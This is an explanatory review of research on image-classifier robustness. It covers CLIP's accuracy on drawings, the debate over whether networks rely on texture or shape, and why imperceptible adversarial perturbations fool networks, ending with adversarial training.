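CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in several ways, including its use of captions, its training method and the size of its training set. To test whether better labels could explain CLIP's robustness, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and then trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, so better labels for the same photographs are unlikely to be the reason.

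The training images themselves are a more likely cause, since the web contains many drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy also depended on how closely a test sketch resembled something in the training data. It was 35% for the sketches with the least similar matches and up to 69% for those with a duplicate.

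A correlation like this doesn't prove that the similar images caused the success, because common, simple drawings may be both easier to classify and more frequent on the web. So the researchers removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s of two images by comparing the numerical codes that an existing CLIP model gives them. They then deleted a web image x if, for any test image t,

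$$s(t,x) > \max_{y \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,y)$$

No remaining web image could be closer to a test picture than the closest image in ImageNet. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell surprisingly little, from 50.2% to 44.8%, and a similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Close look-alikes of the test pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

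But the deletion had left most other drawings in place. An obvious pencil sketch from the web could survive if it wasn't especially close to any test picture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up with the same first author, found that after deletions for six test sets together, at least 6.4% of the images, or around 11 million, were still renditions.

The follow-up study removed the whole style instead. The researchers labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether they kept fine texture or had flat, simplified surfaces. With these labels they trained classifiers to sort about 200 million web images, and set them to accept an image only when they were very sure. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with everything doubtful left out. They also removed misfiled pictures from the test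 sets, and then trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of the same size:

| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP classified 17.8% of the test renditions correctly when trained without renditions, compared with 39.6% when trained on the random web sample. By this measure, a little under half of the second model's accuracy on renditions came from generalising beyond natural images, and the rest depended on exposure to other styles. On most of the rendition tests, the share from generalising was nearer 40%, and it changed little as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers take this as a sign that the share would stay similar with larger training sets,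 although they had too few sorted images to test it.

The sorting also removed ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with drawn elements, but their removal probably explains little of the lost accuracy. The training set in the second row of the table had no ambiguous images either, and adding renditions was enough to restore the accuracy.

The random sample did almost as well as the set with 13 million renditions, although only an estimated 8% to 14% of its pictures, or roughly 4.5 to 8 million, were renditions. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. This fits the finding by Kubilius and colleagues that a network trained on photographs needed only a few examples of each style to match people.

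The two deletion studies seem to disagree because they removed different things. CLIP can do without training drawings that closely resemble the test pictures if it has other drawings to learn from, but it does much worse on drawings when it has trained on photographs and no drawings. The first study leaves open how far CLIP can combine a known category with a known style, for instance by recognising a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. An older result on a smaller network suggests that such transfer is at best partial. In a standard test with four styles, Wang and colleagues report 54% accuracy on sketches for an AlexNet that had learned the categories from photographs, paintings and cartoons.

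### People have seen drawings too

Nearly everyone who takes part in these experiments grew up with picture books, cartoons and road signs. An ImageNet-trained network has very few drawings in its training set, which puts it at a disadvantage unrelated to how it processes images. Kubilius and colleagues noticed that people and networks did about equally well on images that were familiar to both, such as photographs, or strange to both, such as shuffled blocks. People were generally ahead on styles that only they were likely to have seen before, such as cartoons.

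Exposure can't be the whole explanation, however, because people also outperformed networks on eidolons. Hochberg and Brooks reported in 1962 that a child could recognise line drawings without earlier experience of them, though they studied only one child. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite evidence that some other primates can recognise shapes in line drawings.

People and networks also differ in how many renditions they see. Someone who saw a hundred new drawings a day for twenty years would have seen about 730,000, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of the number of renditions in CLIP's random web sample. That model still classified only about 40% of the test renditions correctly, although it had to choose among far more classes than people do in laboratory experiments.

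## Do networks go by texture where people go by shape?

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues made these images to decide between two accounts of how networks recognise objects. The shape hypothesis, the usual view at the time, was that networks combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and then combine those parts into whole objects. The texture hypothesis was that networks rely mostly on surface patterns and less on an object's overall shape.

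### Making a cat with elephant skin

The researchers used style transfer, a technique from 2016 that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. It passes both pictures through a trained network and records how the filters inside respond. Call the response of filter i at position k F_ik. For the cat, the method records these responses position by position, which describes what is where. For the elephant skin, it computes a number for every pair of filters:

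$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

G_ij is large if filters i and j respond strongly at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which features occur together but not where. A program then adjusts the pixels of a third picture until its F resembles the cat's and its G resembles the elephant skin's.

Most man-made things, unlike elephants, have no distinctive surface, so Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many examples side by side, such as rows of bottles, as their textures. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

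The researchers started with the 160 photographs they had used for the silhouettes and 48 textures, three for each category, which the four networks also classified correctly. They then made five cue-conflict images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same.

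### What people and networks answered

Ten people saw all 1,280 images in the sixteen-category laboratory task. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was "no right or wrong answer". If an observer gives the shape category n_s times and the texture category n_t times, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
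| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%). Very deep, very wide and very compact networks also favoured texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

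The formula ignores answers that match neither category, and both people and networks gave many of these. The 96% for people is therefore a share of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, not of all images. The networks' scores are also less precise than the decimals suggest. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.2% for ResNet-50 on the same images, but 26.4% for AlexNet and 11.3% for VGG-16, probably because it used differently trained copies of those two networks.

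Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether people could change their strategy. They told ten more people to ignore the textures and answer by shape, and the results were almost the same as with neutral instructions. They told another ten to ignore the shapes and answer by texture. This group still showed a substantial shape bias and was slower, with a median response time of 0.94 seconds compared with 0.83. The researchers concluded that people use shape by default and find it very hard to ignore. The same result could arise if many of the textures were hard to identify.

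### Objections to the images

The main challenge came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. One of their objections is that the texture in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of contour. This seems right. For example, a network that answers "bottle" for a picture covered in rows of small bottles may be recognising the shapes of those bottles. Kim and colleagues found further signs that the cues are mixed. In cue-conflict images, networks tended to recognise texture best for the same categories they recognised best from pure shape. Their accuracy on the supposed shape cue also tracked their accuracy on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes.

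The best reply to this objection is that people saw the same colours and the same small bottles, and still named the large shape. So people and networks do differ, but the objection is a reason to doubt that "texture" is the right word for the difference.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up a larger area than the shape. Style transfer spreads texture over the whole image because G contains no positions. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested images without textured backgrounds, made by cutting texture images to the outline of an object and leaving the rest white. The 32 people who saw these images still favoured shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker than with the style-transfer images, so the background probably explains part of it, although Geirhos and colleagues warn that shape and texture are harder to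 separate in the cut-out images.

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) also restricted texture to the object, using images of striped squares and dotted circles. Networks could learn to tell the two apart by either pattern or outline. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, the networks classified the images by pattern. This shows that networks can rely on texture over shape even when the background has no texture. It is weak evidence about photographs, though, because the images were only 28 pixels wide, and stripes may be easier to detect than outlines at that size.

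The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's typical silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape. The control with texture instructions can't rule this out, because it used the same icons. Burgert and colleagues' experiment used written names instead of icons but had no cue-conflict images, so the effect of the icons remains unknown.

A survey by Kim and colleagues suggests that the human score is also high because people often can't tell what the texture is, and so can't choose its category. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. People got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

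As a rough calculation, suppose people recognise the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time, independently, and pick one at random when they recognise both. They would then give the shape answer in about 62% of trials and the texture answer in about 26%, for a shape bias of 71%. Unclear textures could therefore explain much of the human shape bias, but probably not all of the 95.9%.

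### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that cue-conflict images measure the wrong thing. These images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, but an ordinary photograph of a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. A network might depend mostly on shape for such photographs and still classify by texture when the two conflict. To measure dependence, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

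They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of sixteen categories. They suppressed "global shape" by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and "local shape" by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose a category name or "not clear". The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each observer kept.

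| Observer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
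| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but only 28% when the image pieces were shuffled in the finer grid. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

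Several of the researchers' choices affect that conclusion. They picked the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens, which had too few. Such photographs probably contain several kinds of clear evidence, so a network that loses one kind can still classify them using the rest. When the researchers tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy kept was only 62% after smoothing and 24% after shuffling. Texture therefore mattered more than the selected photographs suggested, although telling apart 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, may also require finer detail than telling apart sixteen everyday categories. Shuffling did more harm than smoothing in 88% of the classes, so the choice of photographs doesn't explain why shuffling had the larger effect.

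The scoring was stricter for networks than for people: a network's answer counted as correct only if its confidence was above 0.5, while people could guess. When Burgert and colleagues took each network's top answer instead, the local-shape figure for the standard ResNet-50 rose from 28% to 36%. The figure for the more recent ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, almost matching people. The standard ResNet-50 is far behind people under either rule, but most of the gap between ConvNeXtV2 and people came from the scoring.

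Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew the edges from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto otherwise intact photographs. The standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with these edges added and 7% with the full shuffle, so the edges alone could account for about half of the loss. "Local shape" is also a slightly misleading name for what shuffling removes. Each piece in a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so small shapes such as an eye may survive inside a piece, while the arrangement of larger parts is lost.

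The most serious problem is that the two manipulations differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture information, while 6 × 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape information. If shuffling damaged shape more than smoothing damaged texture, a larger loss of accuracy from shuffling doesn't show that the network depends more on shape.

### Matching the damage

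Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. To put the damage from two quite different manipulations on a common scale, they measured how much harder each one made it to separate the categories.

They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and found the combinations of features that best separated the sixteen categories in unaltered photographs. In that space, they divided the spread between categories, S_B, by the spread within categories, S_W. If J is this ratio, the damage done by a manipulation is

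$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

The semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before and 0.5 if the ratio measuring their separability has halved. Jiang and colleagues then compared blur, which suppresses texture, with a warp that distorts shape. At similar SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite order.

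However, Jiang and colleagues changed the manipulation as well as the comparison. Even without matching, their ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy at a strong setting of the warp, compared with 28% for the standard ResNet-50 after 6 × 6 shuffling. A warp bends contours but keeps neighbouring parts together, while shuffling separates the parts and adds false edges. Much of the reversal may come from replacing shuffling with a gentler manipulation. Blur also weakens contours as well as texture, and manipulations that damage hand-designed features equally need not equally damage the features a network uses. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the manipulations and features they chose. It therefore remains unsettled whether a ResNet-50 depends more on shape or on texture in ordinary photographs.

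Cue-conflict and removal tests sometimes agree. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network trained on data from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up mainly edges. The resulting ResNet-34 classified cue-conflict images by shape much more often, and it lost accuracy faster than an ordinary ResNet-34 as the researchers shuffled photographs in ever finer grids. Both tests indicated a shift towards shape, and Kihara and colleagues treat them as complementary.

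### Replacing the ratio

Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias formula. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can even rise because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

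They also object that the usual scoring considers only a few of the classes a network can choose from. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", leaving rabbit off the list changes its answer to "cat", as though it had recognised the cat. This makes little difference for ResNet-50, whose shape bias falls from 22% to just under 20% when all 1,000 classes count.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. A shape image shows only the object's main contours, in white on black. A texture image consists of rearranged patches from inside the object. People found these cues much clearer than those in cue-conflict images, with agreement of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

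The metric uses the position r of the correct class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. For N images, the network's sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

An image scores 1 if the correct class ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for shape and texture, and define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

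| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |
| BagNet-9 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |

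On this measure, the standard ResNet-50 is equally sensitive to shape and texture. Modern training made the network much better at using both cues, but the cue-conflict score did not reflect the improvement. Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 apparently trained with the same recipe, and it kept 62% of its accuracy after fine shuffling instead of 28%.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, had the opposite effect. It made the network less sensitive to both shape and texture, even though the cue-conflict score rose to 74%, much closer to the human score. BagNet-9 is a useful check on the new measure because it uses only windows of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to capture an object's form. As expected, its shape sensitivity is close to zero.

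REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. It never combines conflicting shape and texture cues in one image, so it measures what a network can recognise from each cue, but not which one the network favours. Its white contours don't look like photographs, so low shape sensitivity may partly reflect difficulty with drawings. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, most of the expected differences between training methods disappeared. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether training methods meant to encourage networks to use shape raised scores on it, which assumes those methods work as intended.

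### Transformers and image-text models

Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet show at most a modest shift towards shape, even though they can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. The scores below are also from Kim and colleagues, who this time counted all 1,000 classes in the cue-conflict test.

| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape preference on REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
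| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 19% | 50% |
| InceptionV3 (convolutional) | 56% | 57% |
| ViT-S | 27% | 53% |
| ViT-B | 34% | 53% |
| Swin-S | 21% | 51% |
| Swin-B | 24% | 52% |
| CMT-S | 32% | 58% |
| CMT-B | 33% | 59% |

Swin and CMT are transformers designed to build local detail into larger structures step by step, and CMT also uses convolutions. All six transformers tested still favoured texture on cue-conflict images. InceptionV3, an older convolutional network, scored higher on shape than any of them, so the type of architecture does not by itself determine how much a network relies on shape.

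Image-text models are closer to people. Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, after fitting a simple ImageNet classifier to each. On cue-conflict images, two showed no reliable preference for shape or texture, while all three favoured shape on REFINED-BIAS. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP was the model most like people overall, and it kept almost exactly as much accuracy as people did after fine shuffling.

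The more recent *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a large shape when its interior shows something else. It turned the outlines and main internal edges of objects from 600 photographs into clear openings in a fogged mirror, with part of an unrelated scene visible through them. People choosing from ten options on survey forms recognised 70% of the objects. On nearly the same images, with the same options, Google's gemini-3.8-flash recognised 79% and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna 52%. Seven standalone image networks scored between 4% and 30%, where guessing would give 10%.

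So at least one current model can identify objects by shape better than people can when an image contains misleading content. The low scores of the image networks are harder to interpret, because the fog greatly reduces contrast. In a related test with 1,000 classes, Vadaei and colleagues found that the score of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs, fell from 54% to 15% when they added fog over plain grey. It then fell to 6.5% in the finished images, so most of the loss came before there was any competing scene.

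### Local patterns and large contours

The clearest remaining evidence for a difference between people and the older networks comes from images with only one cue. On REFINED-BIAS, people recognised 99% of the shapes, shown as contours, and 87% of the textures, shown as patches of surface. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 46% for shapes and 63% for textures. People chose from a short list and the networks from 1,000 classes, so their scores can't be compared directly, but people did better on shapes and the networks on textures. The images had no conflicting cues or background texture, so neither can explain this difference.

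"Texture" may be too narrow a term for what the networks use. Geirhos and colleagues count a row of small bottles as texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would call the contours of each bottle local shape. Both terms here describe information from small areas of the image, and the two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. When small patterns and large contours indicated different classes, most of the older networks went by the small patterns, while people went by the large contours.

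People don't depend only on large contours, however. They recognised about three quarters of the photographs that Burgert and colleagues had cut into 36 pieces and shuffled, far more than the standard ResNet-50 did. Human vision therefore seems to make better use of local information as well, and to combine it with the shape of the whole object when that is available. The evidence that people and older networks use local and global information differently is fairly strong. The claim that those networks prefer texture as such is less certain, because it depends on how researchers define and remove texture.

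## Why do changes too small to see fool a network?

An attacker creates an adversarial perturbation by searching among all the changes below some size limit for one that makes a particular network answer wrongly. Noise and blur, by contrast, damage an image in the same way whichever network will classify it. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial perturbations in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Attackers can still find one for practically every photograph that a standard network classifies correctly.

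### The worst case and the average case

To make the earlier definition exact, write an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). If p(c | x) is the network's probability for class c and c* is the correct class, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call a perturbation δ adversarial when

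$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The network's top answer must be wrong, and no number in the list may change by more than ε. The usual limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. Image files normally store each number as one of 256 levels, so these limits allow changes of up to four or eight levels in either direction. People rarely notice such changes, although some CIFAR-10 pictures begin to look different at 8/255.

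A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which no adversarial perturbation exists within the limit. Nobody can check this exactly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each can change by up to eight steps in either direction or stay the same, which gives 17 options per number and about 10^3780 possible perturbations. Researchers instead search for adversarial perturbations with several strong methods and count the images on which all of them fail. A better search might succeed on more images, so a published robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

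*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, presents a public ranking of defended networks that relies mainly on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In a small example from the paper, one network classified 92% of 50 photographs correctly. A simple attack reduced this to 58%, and a more refined pair of attacks reduced it to 52%.

The same ranking lists how two standard networks do on ordinary, corrupted and attacked images:

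| Test images | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.8% | 76.5% |
| Common corruptions | 73.5% | 39.5% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The corruptions are far easier to see than the perturbations, yet they reduce accuracy much less. Accuracy on corruptions is an average over changes that were not designed to fool the network. Robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the limit, so a network could classify almost every slightly altered copy of a photograph correctly and still score zero on that photograph.

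### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the first widely known explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that networks behave too much like linear functions, and that an image has so many pixels that tiny changes can add up to a large one.

Suppose that a class's score is simply a weighted sum of the numbers in the image, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

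$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A standard ImageNet input is 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, their sizes add up to about 150.5. With ε = 4/255, about 0.0157, the score shifts by about 2.4. The tabby cat in the first section had a raw score only 1.4 above grey fox's. If the weights described the difference between those two scores, the perturbation would put grey fox almost 1 point ahead.

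Random changes of the same size would do almost nothing, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The typical shift would then be

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is about 0.006 if all the weights have size 0.001. The aligned perturbation is nearly 400 times as effective as random noise that changes every pixel by exactly as much. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

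Real networks aren't linear, but they may be nearly linear over short distances. The slope of the score with respect to each pixel then replaces the weight. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by computing the slopes once and moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. This single step fooled standard networks on a large share of images, which was good evidence for the linear account.

Later attacks are evidence that linearity isn't the full explanation. If a network were linear within the limit on perturbation size, one step would give the worst perturbation. But attacks that take many small steps and recompute the slopes after each one work better, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, so the network's curvature must matter even over these short distances.

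The formula also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. Adversarially trained networks take in as many pixels as standard ones but are much harder to fool, so the large number of inputs can't be the whole cause.

### Features that predict the class but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues suggested that networks have those weights because photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class, although people don't notice them. A network learns to use these patterns because training rewards anything that improves its accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with very small changes.

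Suppose that cat photographs were on average 1/255 brighter than dog photographs at a certain thousand pixels. The difference at any one pixel would be useless, but the average over all thousand could help a network tell cats from dogs. If each of those pixels in a cat photograph were darkened by 2/255, nobody would notice, but the average would now match a dog photograph.

For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is a function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful but non-robust if

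$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where the minimum covers all perturbations within the limit. On ordinary images the feature points to the right class on average, while under attack it points to the wrong one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with an unusual training set:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
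2. For each training photograph they picked a class at random and computed a small perturbation that made the network choose it. A photograph of a dog might now get the answer "cat" while still looking like a dog.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the new class, so that most of the labels looked plainly wrong to a person.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
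5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network got about 63% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. In its training images, the visible animal was no help in predicting the label. Only the perturbations matched the labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of those classes.

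A stricter version gave every image the label of the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned from the dogs' visible appearance would classify ordinary photographs of dogs as frogs. The trained network still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the fragile patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

Other evidence also supports this explanation. It accounts for why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Both networks have learned from similar photographs, so they probably use some of the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also made a set of images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on those images in the ordinary way was somewhat robust, even though it had never trained on an attacked image.

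The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial perturbations work this way. Some may depend on quirks of one network that correspond to nothing in real photographs. The second network would have learned nothing useful from these, but it could still have reached 63% by learning from the rest.

### How many images does a network accept as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues studied the problem geometrically. For each class, they defined the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images, including meaningless ones, that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence, stopping once it passed 90%.

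They then measured in how many directions the samples spread out. The covariance matrix of the samples has one eigenvalue λ for each independent direction, equal to the variance in that direction. The measure, called the participation ratio, is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in any others, d is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, d is 36/18, or 2, because one direction has most of the variance. A set that varies in only one direction has d = 1.

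| Network | Numbers per image | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's set. Nearly all the samples from these standard networks looked like noise to people. CLIP's figures were just as high for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

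A set that spreads in almost every direction lies close to almost every point. In a room, a random point is usually nearer to a sheet hung across it than to a single thread, because the sheet extends in one more direction. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case, an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random among images with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

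$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each of them adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. With D = 3,072 this term is about 510 for a 10-dimensional set and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The second term allows for the ellipsoid's limited size in the directions it does cover.

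In their simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for small d to about 50 for a set with all 3,072 dimensions. An attacker still couldn't reach that far, since changing every number by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3. The measurements on real networks are more convincing. Distances from random noise to the network's set were around 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were similar but slightly shorter.

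If the size of these sets causes adversarial examples, robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and report what they call a clear negative correlation between the sets' dimension and robust accuracy, although they give no coefficient. The dimension was about 3,060 in the standard network, which had 0% robust accuracy. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. It averaged about 250 in the most robust networks, still far above the 10 or so for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dog and horse had dimensions of 80 to 140, and some samples from them looked like those animals.

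The correlation is less informative than it appears because the search starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. Random noise varies equally in all directions, and a million samples of it would score about 3,063 on this measure. A standard network becomes confident after tiny changes, so its samples are still almost pure noise and score nearly the same. The "dimension" therefore partly measures how far the search moved from its starting point, which makes its link with distance and robustness less surprising.

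Strikingly, nearly any pattern of noise still lies right beside an image that a network confidently labels "cat". But none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional sets. Until someone trains a network that way and it becomes more robust, the large sets could be a consequence of whatever makes networks fragile, or another way of describing it.

Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features can't explain why robust networks have smaller sets overall. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns also loses thousands of ways to become confident, which might shrink its sets. The three explanations are largely compatible. Training gives weight to fragile patterns, small changes to those patterns add up across many pixels, and images that the network confidently misclassifies therefore lie close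 to every photograph. The mislabelled-image experiment is the strongest single piece of evidence, because researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. Researchers still don't agree on an explanation.

### Training on the worst case

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper from 2017, Madry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

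$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation that gives the greatest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep that loss as low as possible.

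The training program attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. It can only approximate the inner maximum, usually by taking about ten small steps and undoing any change beyond ε. Each training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

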